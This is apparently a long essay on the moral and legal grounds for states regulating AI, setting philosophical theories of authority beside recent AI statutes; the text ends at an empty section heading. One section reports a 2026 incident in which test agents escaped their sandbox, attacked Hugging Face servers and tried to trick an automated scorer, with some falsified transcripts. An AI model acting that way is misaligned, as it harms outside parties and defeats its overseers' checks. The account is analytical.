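# The legitimate jurisdiction of states over AI development and deployment

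## What is a state claiming when it claims jurisdiction over AI?

Governments now regulate the chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models, the models themselves and what people may do with them. Jurisdiction is the range of persons, places and subjects over which a body may make, judge or enforce rules. A state (here a sovereign country, not a US state such as California) claims jurisdiction over AI whenever it orders a developer to publish a document, report an accident or withdraw a product. It makes a legal claim that its constitution and international law allow the order. It usually also makes a moral claim that the developer ought to comply and that officials do no wrong if they punish a refusal. Public debate about AI regulation often fails to distinguish the two claims.

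### Three senses of political authority

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls a state a *de facto* authority if it keeps public order and people generally obey it because many of them, or at least its officials, believe it has a right to their obedience. A state can meet this definition even if that belief is false, and philosophers have given "authority" three meanings in trying to determine whether it is true.

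The weakest claim a state can make is that it has a liberty to rule. This means it does no wrong by issuing orders and enforcing them, but this liberty alone gives nobody a duty to obey. For example, inspectors might seal a data centre because they believe a model inside it is dangerous. If their government has only a liberty to rule, the inspectors act permissibly, but the company's engineers may also be acting permissibly if they move the work elsewhere.

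A power to impose duties goes further. Promising is an everyday example, since a person creates an obligation just by saying certain words. A legislature with the same kind of power changes what people morally owe by passing a law. For example, under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), a developer of the most advanced models has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it has 72 hours from when it has good reason to believe that one has occurred. Neither number has any moral significance of its own, so if a developer has a moral duty to meet either deadline, the duty exists because a legislature chose that deadline.

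Philosophers call a reason of this kind content-independent, because its force comes from who issued the rule and not from the rule's merits. Joseph Raz, the legal philosopher with the most influential account, added that an authoritative rule excludes some of the subject's own reasons from consideration. A developer who thinks an incident report is pointless, for example, is not supposed to weigh that opinion when deciding whether to meet the deadline. Other philosophers accept a duty not to interfere with enforcement but no duty to obey.

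A right to rule combines the liberty and the power with a claim against the state's subjects, who therefore owe the state their obedience. Some theorists think this makes for a better political community, because rulers and subjects recognise each other as free and equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that all three senses also presuppose that other states and outsiders have duties not to interfere.

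An argument for regulating AI can establish one of these claims without establishing the others. Suppose a company is about to release a model that would help amateurs make a biological weapon. The danger is a strong reason to think that officials are permitted to stop the release by force. It does not show that the company must accept the officials' definition of a dangerous model or complete their paperwork.

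A law can also impose duties without a fine for breaking them, as California's SB 53 does for smaller frontier developers. A frontier developer is, roughly, a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. SB 53 defines it as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a model and must report critical incidents, but the Act's civil penalty applies only to "large" ones, those whose revenue together with affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

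### Rightful rule and accepted rule

Political philosophers and social scientists use the word "legitimacy" differently. For most political philosophers, it means that a body's rule is rightful. Sociologists since Max Weber have often used it to mean that people believe the rule is rightful, which is better called perceived legitimacy. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, takes the sociological view and applies it mainly to the power of AI systems and the companies behind them. Abiri argues that good performance does not produce acceptance. Social media platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, but still faced a crisis over why a handful of firms should set the terms of public speech. Abiri recommends making rules in institutions the public already recognises, giving reasons ordinary people can follow, and offering people a real chance to contest decisions.

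Acceptance of a law is poor evidence that a state had the right to make it, though states have good reason to want acceptance because willing compliance takes less effort than force. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that Illinois' own frontier AI law, SB 315, passed 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it would bind. A company may support a law because it is fair, or because it requires little more than the company already does. The California Legislature had found that the major developers were already voluntarily publishing safety frameworks of the required kind. Objections to a law are equally poor evidence that a state lacked the right to make it. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that Illinois would make private auditors reach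 "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. That may be a good criticism of the audit clause, but it does not show that Illinois lacked the authority to enact it.

### Making rules, judging and enforcing

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three kinds by function. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make rules for particular people and conduct. Adjudicative jurisdiction is the power of a court or tribunal to hear a case against a particular party. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to compel compliance, for example by searching premises, seizing property, collecting a fine or making an arrest.

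A government can hold one of these powers without the others. Suppose a country passes a law covering any AI model its residents use, wherever the developer is based. The law applies to foreign companies, but the country's courts may be unable to hear a case against one that has no office, staff or other sufficient connection there. Even if a court rules against the company, officials cannot enter a data centre abroad and switch off the machines without the host country's permission. Courts also regularly apply rules that their own state did not make, as when an English judge decides a contract dispute under Japanese law. Police who arrest a suspect for extradition enforce another country's criminal law without deciding whether the suspect is guilty.

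Statutes on AI also have to settle where they apply and who enforces them. New York's RAISE Act expressly covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. California's SB 53 has no equivalent clause, and its definition of a frontier developer does not refer to location. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, but only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, and a court must award it. New York's Attorney General has a similar power to sue, but an office within the Department of Financial Services can also impose some smaller penalties itself, after notice and a hearing. US constitutional law determines how far a state may legislate on AI when the federal government objects, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

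### From chips to use

A government also has to choose when to step in. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides an AI system's life into development, in which a company designs, trains and enhances a model, and deployment, in which people use it. A company building a new language model would go through the following stages.

A company developing AI needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, meaning the chips and data centres that do the calculation. A large training run can take thousands of specialised chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these inputs to govern because officials can detect it, count it and deny people access to it, and because only a few firms operate at key points in its supply chain. Data, algorithms and finished models are far easier to copy. Governments already restrict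 chip exports and subsidise chip production, and they could also register chip owners.

**Research and design.** The company's researchers decide how many layers the network will have, which data to use and how many times the model will see each data point. At this stage they produce mostly ideas. A state could fund the work, classify it or restrict its publication, but it would find little to inspect.

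**Training.** Training uses more compute than any other part of development and produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A state could require notice or permission before a training run begins. New York in effect requires registration. A large frontier developer may not develop a frontier model wholly or partly in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons, but nothing about the model's safety. California, New York and Illinois all count the operations used in later fine-tuning, along with those in the original run, toward the 10^26 threshold.

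**Internal testing and use.** Before a company releases a model, its staff test it and may rely on it for their daily work. In all three US states' laws, a company "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, and sharing it with outside evaluators does not count. A model used only inside the company is therefore not legally deployed, whatever its use. The California Legislature partly closed this gap by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;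 a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* uses the same thresholds.

A state could require tests, disclosures or approval when a developer releases a model. California and New York chose disclosure. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time of release, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments and of the role outside evaluators played. Neither state's Act lets an official refuse to allow the release.

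**Use.** Once people have the model, a state can regulate what they do with it and require reports of accidents. The reporting duty is narrow. In both California and New York, the theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, the episode counts even without injury if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Other laws prohibit particular purposes. According to the National Law Review, Texas forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system to encourage self-harm or crime, regardless of the model's size.

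The stage at which a state intervenes affects how hard the rule is to justify. After an accident, officials can point to a victim, but rules on chips or research restrict people who have harmed nobody and may never do so, which officials can justify only by predicting harm. Waiting is also risky, because nobody can reliably recall a model's weights once others have copied them.

### What governments claim in late 2026

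The European Union has the broadest powers. It is not a state, but it legislates with powers that its member states have transferred to it. Its AI Act has bound providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

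The American laws are similar because lawmakers copied from one another. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 while objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought it into line with California's law. Illinois went further than both states, and Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) identifies its Act, signed on 6 July 2026, as the first in the country to require annual independent audits of large developers. The bill passed by the state Senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, barred developers and auditors from holding a financial interest in each other and barred paying auditors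 based on the result. Before the governor signed, CBS News reported a maximum penalty of $3 million per violation; a summary of the signed Act by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, adds a lower maximum of $1 million for a first violation.

| Government and law | What it regulates | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union: AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Providers that place such models on the EU market, with stricter rules for models that pose "systemic risk" | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; for systemic-risk models also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
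| California Legislature: SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Published safety framework (large developers); transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York State Senate: RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | The same class of developers, where the model has a link to New York | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement on file | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing statement |
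| Illinois General Assembly: SB 315, in stages from 1 January 2027 | The same class of developers | Incident reports within 72 hours; from 2028, a published framework and an annual independent audit | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| China: measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026 | Services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally | In the December 2025 draft: tell users that they are dealing with AI, and step in at signs of dependence or crisis | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other authorities | In the December 2025 draft: suspension of the service, besides penalties under other laws |
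| United Kingdom | No statute on frontier AI | None specific to frontier models | Existing regulators, each in its own field | None specific to frontier models |

For a company with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion, the maximum European penalty is $300 million, while the maximum in California is $1 million per violation. The Chinese measures instead concern the relationship between a service and its user, so they could apply to a company whose model is far too small to fall under the California or New York laws.

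All of these are legal powers, and a legal power exists when the right body has followed the right procedure within the limits of its constitution. Whether using that power is morally right is a separate question. Legislatures have passed valid laws that commanded terrible things, and John Locke, who thought governments draw their authority from consent, denied that even consent could entitle a ruler to "destroy, enslave, or designedly impoverish" the people. A court could uphold SB 53 against every challenge without settling whether a developer who thinks the law misguided has any moral duty to follow it. Similarly, Britain's lack of a statute does not show that Parliament would wrong anyone by passing one. Both questions depend on what could give a state moral authority over a developer.

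## On what grounds may a state regulate AI at all?

Political philosophers have mostly based a state's moral authority on one of four grounds: the consent of the people it governs, the need to secure ends such as safety and justice, citizens' equal right to decide things together, and the protection of people from harm by others. Two imaginary companies help show how much AI regulation each ground would support. The first, a frontier developer, has tested its new model and cannot rule out that it would help an amateur build a weapon able to kill thousands of people. The second has twelve employees and sells software for ranking job applicants. Its software may keep a qualified person from getting an interview, and that person may never learn why.

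### Consent

In *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke (1690) started from the premise that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political power "without his own consent". People who agree to form a community also agree to let the majority act for it, since Locke thought unanimity "next to impossible ever to be had". Few people have ever made such an agreement, so he added tacit consent. Anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory agrees to obey its laws while he does so, even if he has "a lodging only for a week". On this view, a state could regulate an AI company from the day it rented an office there, and would lose that power when the company left.

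David Hume thought that residence could not show consent. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a man carried onto a ship by others must obey the captain or jump into a stormy sea, and he stays aboard only to avoid drowning. Defenders of tacit consent reply that people often bind themselves to avoid something terrible, as soldiers do when they promise to lay down their arms if the enemy spares them. A. John Simmons, a leading modern follower of Locke, set a stricter test. Silence or residence counts as consent only if everyone understands it that way, it is clear how and when to consent, consenting is not difficult, and refusing would not be too harmful to the person.

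A company comes closer than most people do to consenting to a state's authority. Its founders choose where to register it, sign documents to do so, and can often move. But probably no one understands registration as agreement to every AI law a legislature may pass later. And a twelve-person firm whose customers all live in one country cannot realistically leave.

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, accepts the awkward result. He calls a state justified if it is morally acceptable and people have good reason to prefer it to having no state. He calls it legitimate only towards the people who have freely consented to it, and he believes that no existing state is legitimate towards even a majority of its subjects. Because a good state still deserves support, both companies would have a moral reason not to undermine a decent regulator, but neither would have a duty to obey it just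 because it had issued an order.

Critics think consent theorists give too much weight to refusal. Someone could withhold consent from a perfectly just state out of spite, or to enjoy its protection without contributing to it. Simmons replies that a state can protect those who want protection without making everyone a member, and that it could give unwilling residents fewer duties and fewer benefits. Such an arrangement is easier to imagine for a recluse than for a company whose product could endanger everyone else.

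### Ends that nobody may refuse

Functionalists justify a state's authority by what the state achieves, whether or not people agreed to be governed by it. They argue that some ends are too urgent for people to opt out of, that only coordinated action can achieve them, and that a state is the only or best body to coordinate it. They differ about which ends these are. Christopher Wellman argues that the state rescues people from the violence and insecurity they would suffer without one. Allen Buchanan emphasises a minimally just system of cooperation. Jeremy Waldron argues that people have a natural duty to support the institutions that justice requires, and Anna Stilz, in her early work, stressed the property and contract rights that people need in order to be free.

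This power extends as far as its purpose requires. Officials could test dangerous models and make companies share information about attacks, because no single company could organise this for the whole industry. They could not use the same argument to justify protecting a domestic developer from foreign competition.

A duty to obey is harder to establish on these grounds. Wellman points out that one person's disobedience rarely has a noticeable effect on a state's ability to do its job. He therefore adds a principle of fairness, which says that people who benefit from others' restraint must do their own share. Robert Nozick's counterexample is a neighbourhood whose residents take turns entertaining everyone over loudspeakers. A resident who has enjoyed the broadcasts does not seem to owe a day of her own. Functionalists answer that people can live well without broadcasts but not without security.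 The hiring firm's duty depends on the fairness principle because the firm is one of thousands of small companies. A frontier developer is one of only a handful, so if it alone ignored the rules, the public could lose much of the protection they provide.

Simmons calls one of his two further objections the boundary problem. Suppose the United States moved its border a few miles south into Mexico, gave the residents citizenship and governed them fairly. Most people think those residents would still have a serious complaint, but they would have no complaint if good government were enough for authority. Some functionalists reply that the example misleads, because states that annex territory nearly always treat the population badly. *The Irrelevance of History* (2020) defends the view that a state's right to rule a territory depends on how well it now secures people's freedom.

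In her review of Simmons's *Boundaries of Authority* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Stilz concedes more to him, agreeing that even a perfectly just state may not impose itself on people who do not want it. But she argues that a state may subject the unwilling where this is essential to other people's freedom. Americans' freedom did not depend on ruling those Mexicans. A state may, however, rule an anarchist who regularly deals with his neighbours, because protecting their rights requires common rules and someone to enforce them. On this reasoning, a state could insist on regulating a developer in its own capital, but having excellent AI inspectors would not entitle it to take over the supervision of a neighbouring country's laboratories.

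The particularity objection concerns which institution a person must support. Amnesty International does valuable work, but it cannot demand dues from people who never joined. Similarly, a developer might accept a duty to reduce the risk of catastrophe but choose to meet it by funding independent research instead of completing a government's forms. Functionalists answer that the state differs from other good causes because it settles what people owe each other by defining property, contracts and crimes, so nobody can treat others justly while ignoring its rules. This answer works well for rules that companies must share, such as a common definition of a reportable incident, and less well where a voluntary body could do the same job. However, a voluntary body could not compel a company to disclose an accident it preferred to keep quiet.

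### An equal say

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano bases authority on how a community makes decisions. People who live together affect one another's interests so deeply that they need common rules. They disagree about what the rules should be, and everyone's judgement is fallible and biased towards their own interests. Giving each person an equal say is therefore the way to treat all of them publicly as equals. Someone who disobeys a democratic law because he thinks it mistaken puts his own judgement above that of his fellow citizens.

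This gives legislatures broad power and their subjects a real duty to obey. It suits questions that have no single correct answer, such as how long a developer should have to report an incident. But a majority has no authority to take away some citizens' votes or basic liberties, because doing so would deny the equality on which its own authority depends.

Michael Huemer, a philosophical anarchist, rejects the argument in *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013). A private person may not make rules for his neighbours and lock up those who break them, and Huemer thinks that none of the usual theories explains why a government may. He imagines people drinking together who vote that one of them must pay the whole bill. Their majority does not entitle them to take his money. Christiano can reply that the drinkers do not need a collective decision, since each can pay for his own drinks and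 go home. People who live near a data centre, or who could die in an epidemic that a model helped to start, cannot separate their affairs so easily.

That reply still leaves open who should vote. *Democratic Authority and the Boundary Problem* (Simmons 2013) contrasts theories that trace authority to a state's history with its subjects and theories that derive it from a state's present features, such as just institutions. Democratic procedures are a present feature. A majority can settle a dispute among the members of a community, but something else must first determine who the members are. The answer matters for AI because a model that a few thousand people build in one city may affect many millions who have no vote there.

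### Harm to others

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over someone against his will only "to prevent harm to others". His own good is not a sufficient reason, and neither is the majority's dislike of what he does. Mill counted a definite risk of damage as harm, as well as damage itself. But he did not think every harm justified interference. A candidate who loses out in a competitive examination suffers from a rival's success, but Mill thought society should step in only if the rival had used force, fraud or treachery.

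Mill also discussed goods that have both innocent and criminal uses. He thought the state could ban the manufacture of poison if people bought it only to commit murder. But people also buy poison for useful purposes, and a ban would burden them too, so he preferred to make sellers record each buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. An AI model that answers questions about viruses is similar, because medical researchers want it as well as potential criminals. The comparison weakens once a developer publishes the model's weights, because later users can then get the model without going through a seller who could keep such records.

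Libertarians accept protection from harm as a ground for regulation, and little else. Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends only a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. Even that state has to decide what to do about actions that might hurt someone but probably won't. Nozick saw that a ban on all risk would forbid almost everything, and he found no natural point at which a risk becomes large enough to violate a person's rights. The state also could not allow dangerous acts and make whoever causes harm pay afterwards, because nobody can compensate the dead and people would live in fear.

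Nozick's solution was to let a community prohibit a risky activity if it compensates those whom the prohibition seriously disadvantages. It may bar an epileptic from driving, even though he might drive for years without an accident, but it should make up the disadvantage, for instance by helping with the cost of taxis. Nozick limited this to activities that are common and important in people's lives, so a man stopped from playing Russian roulette on strangers is owed nothing. His principle probably would not require the public to compensate a developer if officials blocked the release of its model. The developer may have spent an enormous amount on training, but training one of the world's largest models is not a normal part of anybody's life.

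Mill's critics object that almost any conduct affects others, so a government could present nearly every rule as protection from harm. The reply is that harm alone does not justify a rule, and officials must also show that the rule would reduce the harm without doing more damage than it prevents.

Anarchists can accept much of this because they do not think it gives the state any special status. Simmons argues that anyone may restrain a would-be rapist, and that even the government of the Third Reich was therefore justified in punishing rape. In Huemer's example, passengers in a leaking lifeboat refuse to bail. Another passenger may force them to bail if everyone will otherwise drown, but he does not gain a general right to give them orders.

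### The two companies compared

| Ground | Frontier developer | Hiring firm |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The state has authority if the company really agreed to its rule when it chose to operate there | The same condition applies, but a small local firm has less chance to refuse |
| Urgent ends | The state may stop a dangerous release and organise common tests and reports | The state may forbid discrimination as a matter of basic justice |
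| Equal say | The company must accept the legislature's thresholds and deadlines even if it thinks them mistaken | The legislature may go beyond preventing harm, for instance by giving every applicant a right to human review |
| Harm to others | The state may stop a release if the risk to the public is large enough | The state may act against wrongful harm, such as deception, but not against ordinary disappointment |
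| Anarchist critics | Anyone, including officials, may stop a grave danger; the company owes no obedience as such | Officials may stop fraud, but have no general power to supervise hiring |

Everyone in the table could approve of stopping the frontier developer if its model were about to cause a massacre. Even a person who denies that any government has authority can agree, because he would let a private citizen do the same. The disagreement is over routine administration. Simmons and Huemer would not recognise a duty to file a quarterly summary simply because the law requires one, whereas Christiano would expect the company to file it even if its engineers thought it useless.

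The theories conflict much sooner over the hiring firm. In Nozick's minimal state, officials would enforce the firm's contracts with employers but would not audit its software for fairness, since an employer who declines to interview someone has not used force or fraud. A follower of Buchanan could call the same refusal unjust if it depended on the applicant's race. Mill's remarks on competition are consistent with both views, because he did not say whether an unfair examiner wrongs the candidate in the way a cheating rival does.

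So the choice of theory matters most for the small firm, where officials can establish the facts fairly easily by comparing how often the software rejects equally qualified men and women. People with different political philosophies can agree on what to do about a sufficiently dangerous model and still disagree about whether the frontier developer's model is dangerous.

### How likely must the harm be?

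One way to weigh an uncertain harm is to multiply its size by its probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 50,000 deaths gives an expected toll of 50 deaths, which would justify considerable inconvenience to one company. But the result is only as reliable as the probability, and there have not been enough AI catastrophes to calculate one. Simmons notes that people justify coercion against a general presumption in favour of liberty. That presumption puts the burden of proof on the state but doesn't settle how much proof the state must offer.

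The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. According to the report, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

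The report does not recommend particular policies, but it offers considerable support for precaution. A developer who publishes a dangerous model's weights cannot recall them, whereas officials who delay a safe model can reverse their decision a month later. Still, "cannot rule out" is a very low standard. Nobody can rule out that a chemistry textbook will help a poisoner, and a government that acted on this standard alone could forbid almost any powerful tool.

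The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base restrictions on speculative estimates. In a 2024 essay on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster, they argued that forecasters have no comparable past events to count and no established theory from which to derive a number, which leaves only personal judgement. They also argued that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

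Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) predicts that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They therefore prefer resilience to restrictions on who may have powerful models. Better computer security, for example, protects a hospital from human and AI attackers alike. They argue that restricting models would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society more fragile if the restrictions failed. They later clarified that "normal" did not mean harmless or predictable. In a joint statement in November 2025, they and a group of forecasters who expect much faster progress, including Daniel Kokotajlo, agreed that transparency, auditing and reporting were beneficial.

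The remaining dispute is mostly about prohibition, and it is narrower than either side's rhetoric suggests. It seems reasonable to demand stronger evidence for heavier burdens. A frontier developer can write an incident report in a few days, and the report supplies some of the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor find missing. Blocking a release deprives the company of revenue and the public of a useful product, so officials should first have test results from that model, not just a general forecast. Resilience can also require coercion. To make biological attacks harder, a government might have to force DNA suppliers to screen their customers, and new defences can take years to build.

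### Harm before release

In July 2026, AI models harmed outsiders while their developer was still testing them. OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents, meaning programs that plan and carry out many steps with software tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Instead, they exploited flaws in Artifactory, an internal service for installing software, to reach the internet and leave one another messages.

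On 10 July an agent found 14 exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next two days agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers, gained full control of at least one and obtained a limited amount of private data. An agent had already broken into an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research group. They concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about the test's automated scorer, so that they could trick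 it into passing them on impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI received a security alert on 19 July and connected its agents with the attack the next day. In late May, an internal OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was.

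These facts count strongly against a rule that would let the state act only on deployment. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of the damage came from a research model that the company never intended to release. A regulator limited to deployment would have had no occasion to examine that model. Testing was also more dangerous than ordinary use in one respect, because OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards of its public products. In later experiments, the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than a hundred. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

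For Mill or Nozick, it does not matter that the models were still in the laboratory, because the company that ran the test exposed Hugging Face to the risk, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. Even so, California's reporting duty does not fit the case well. The attack injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only under the clause on models that deceive their developers. Of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues evaluated, about 7% had parts that agents had falsified, but on a small scale and to fool a scorer.

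The incident is much weaker evidence about the risk of mass casualties. The agents stole data and credentials, but neither report shows that they could have helped someone make a biological weapon. It is also unclear whether a licence would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs and did not understand them, and an official who read an application before training began would have known less. Existing law on negligence and computer crime might also cover part of what happened. However, prosecutors often have to prove intent, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed that OpenAI had none.

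Outsiders know about the attack largely because OpenAI chose to cooperate. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices and took no payment apart from free use of its models. OpenAI decided which dates they could investigate, and it could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) relies on OpenAI's technical report to describe what the company had missed. A state with the power to inspect could check such an account itself.

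The attack therefore supports public rules on how companies contain and monitor capable agents during tests, and a duty to report containment failures. It does not support equal control over all work before release. The danger to Hugging Face arose when OpenAI ran persistent agents, with tools for breaking into software, behind a barrier they could get through. Sketching a new network design and buying chips posed no danger to it.

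## Does a state have authority over developers who know more than it does?

When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test in July 2026, the company's engineers almost certainly knew more about them than any official did. If officials wrote a public rule on containing agents, they would be telling such engineers how to do work the engineers understand better. Raz's theory of authority suits this problem well because it makes a government's authority over a person depend on whether that person would do better by following its orders.

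### The service conception

Raz was answering Robert Paul Wolff, an anarchist philosopher who believed that everyone has a duty to act on her own assessment of right and wrong, and that anyone who obeys an order just because somebody gave it neglects that duty. Raz replied that people who insist on deciding everything for themselves sometimes act worse than they would under someone else's direction. On his account, which he called the service conception, an authority serves the people it directs by helping them do what they already had good reason to do.

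Under the dependence thesis, an authority should base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people it addresses. A developer already has reason not to let its agents attack strangers, so an official who orders it to monitor its tests is acting on a reason the developer shares. These reasons need not favour the developer. *Functional and Existential Authorities* (Cyr, 2015) discusses Raz's example of a military commander, who should put his country's defence above his soldiers' interests because the soldiers should do the same. Authorities may also allow for administrative convenience, for instance by making every company use the same form.

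The normal justification thesis is the test of legitimate authority. A body normally has authority over a person if she would probably follow the reasons that apply to her better by treating its orders as binding than by working out what to do herself. The comparison covers many decisions, so a developer that would be right about 90 of its next 100 releases does better by following a regulator that would be right about 95, even though the developer will occasionally obey a wrong order.

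Under Raz's preemption thesis, an order replaces some of the developer's other reasons. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, explains this by comparing requests with orders. If you ask a friend to help carry your groceries, you expect her to weigh the request against whatever else she has to do. A mother who tells her son to wash the dishes does not want him to weigh that against a game of tennis. Raz compares this with a court's final judgment, after which the parties can no longer rely on their original dispute. If a regulator has already considered the cost of delay in setting a 30-day testing period, a developer who shortens the period because delay is expensive counts that cost twice. The developer's engineers may still think the period is too long, and say so, as long as they do not act on that opinion.

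Some philosophers think it is irrational to ignore the facts of a particular case. Raz answered that people should look out for clear mistakes and otherwise follow the rule. If a regulator ordered a company to publish a security flaw before anyone could repair it, an engineer could see that the order was a mistake without reconsidering the whole question of when flaws should be disclosed.

The independence condition protects choices that people should make for themselves even if they choose badly, because Raz held that deciding for oneself is sometimes more important than deciding correctly (Specyal 2012, *Razian Authority and Law*). He argued that people are not fully themselves if others take too many of their decisions, and that they need practice in relying on themselves because they will often have nobody else. Government psychologists might choose better friends for a man than he would,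 but he should still choose his own. An adult should probably also decide for herself whether to confide in a chatbot about her marriage.

### Authority over one person but not another

The normal justification thesis compares a particular person's judgement with a particular body's orders, so its result can change with the person and the subject matter. *The Domain of Authority* (Knowles, 2007) expresses this as a relation between an authority, a subject and a domain. In an example Knowles borrows from Locke, a sergeant can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon but not to hand over a penny of his money. Knowles adds that an order can no longer end debate once there is real doubt about whether it falls inside the domain.

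Hershovitz uses three medical cases to illustrate the difference between persons. A patient who knows no medicine should follow his doctor's instructions about which drug to take. A doctor who falls ill need not follow the instructions of his mother, who has no training and likes folk remedies. But because he is too emotionally involved to judge his own case well, he may have to follow the instructions of a colleague who knows slightly less about the illness.

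This makes authority domain-specific, so a state may have it over one subject and lack it over another. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz suggested that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, although most other people are. Governments recognise no such exception. According to Specyal, Raz thought that legal systems typically claim authority to regulate every kind of behaviour, and that they sometimes claim more authority than they have. Specyal objects that officials who accepted both the claim and the independence condition would contradict themselves. He recommends that Raz stop attributing such a broad claim to legal systems, because a state could claim to be the highest authority in its territory without claiming to regulate everything. Parents, for instance, outrank teachers and babysitters even if they do not try to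 control everything their children do.

A frontier developer is in much the same position as the pharmacologist. Its staff trained the model, ran the tests and saw the failures, whereas an official may have only a summary. If authority depended only on knowledge, the developer would owe the state no obedience on AI safety, while the twelve-person hiring firm would owe a good deal, since it probably employs nobody who knows how to test software for discrimination. A government would then have the least authority over the companies whose mistakes could do the most damage.

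The comparison with the pharmacologist fails in one respect, because she is one person and a company's knowledge is spread among its employees. Shortly before the July attack, for example, the OpenAI staff handling a related security problem did not grasp the importance of what colleagues had seen weeks earlier. A rule requiring staff to report such observations to a named safety officer could have helped the company, even if the official who wrote it had never trained a model.

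Like the sick doctor, developers have interests that can distort their judgement. Managers who have spent heavily on a model want to believe that it is ready for release. Officials have biases too. They may fear blame for an accident more than they value a useful product, or want to protect a domestic company from its rivals. A fair comparison has to count both sets of biases, so a conflict of interest weakens the developer's case but does not by itself establish the state's.

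### A race between two companies

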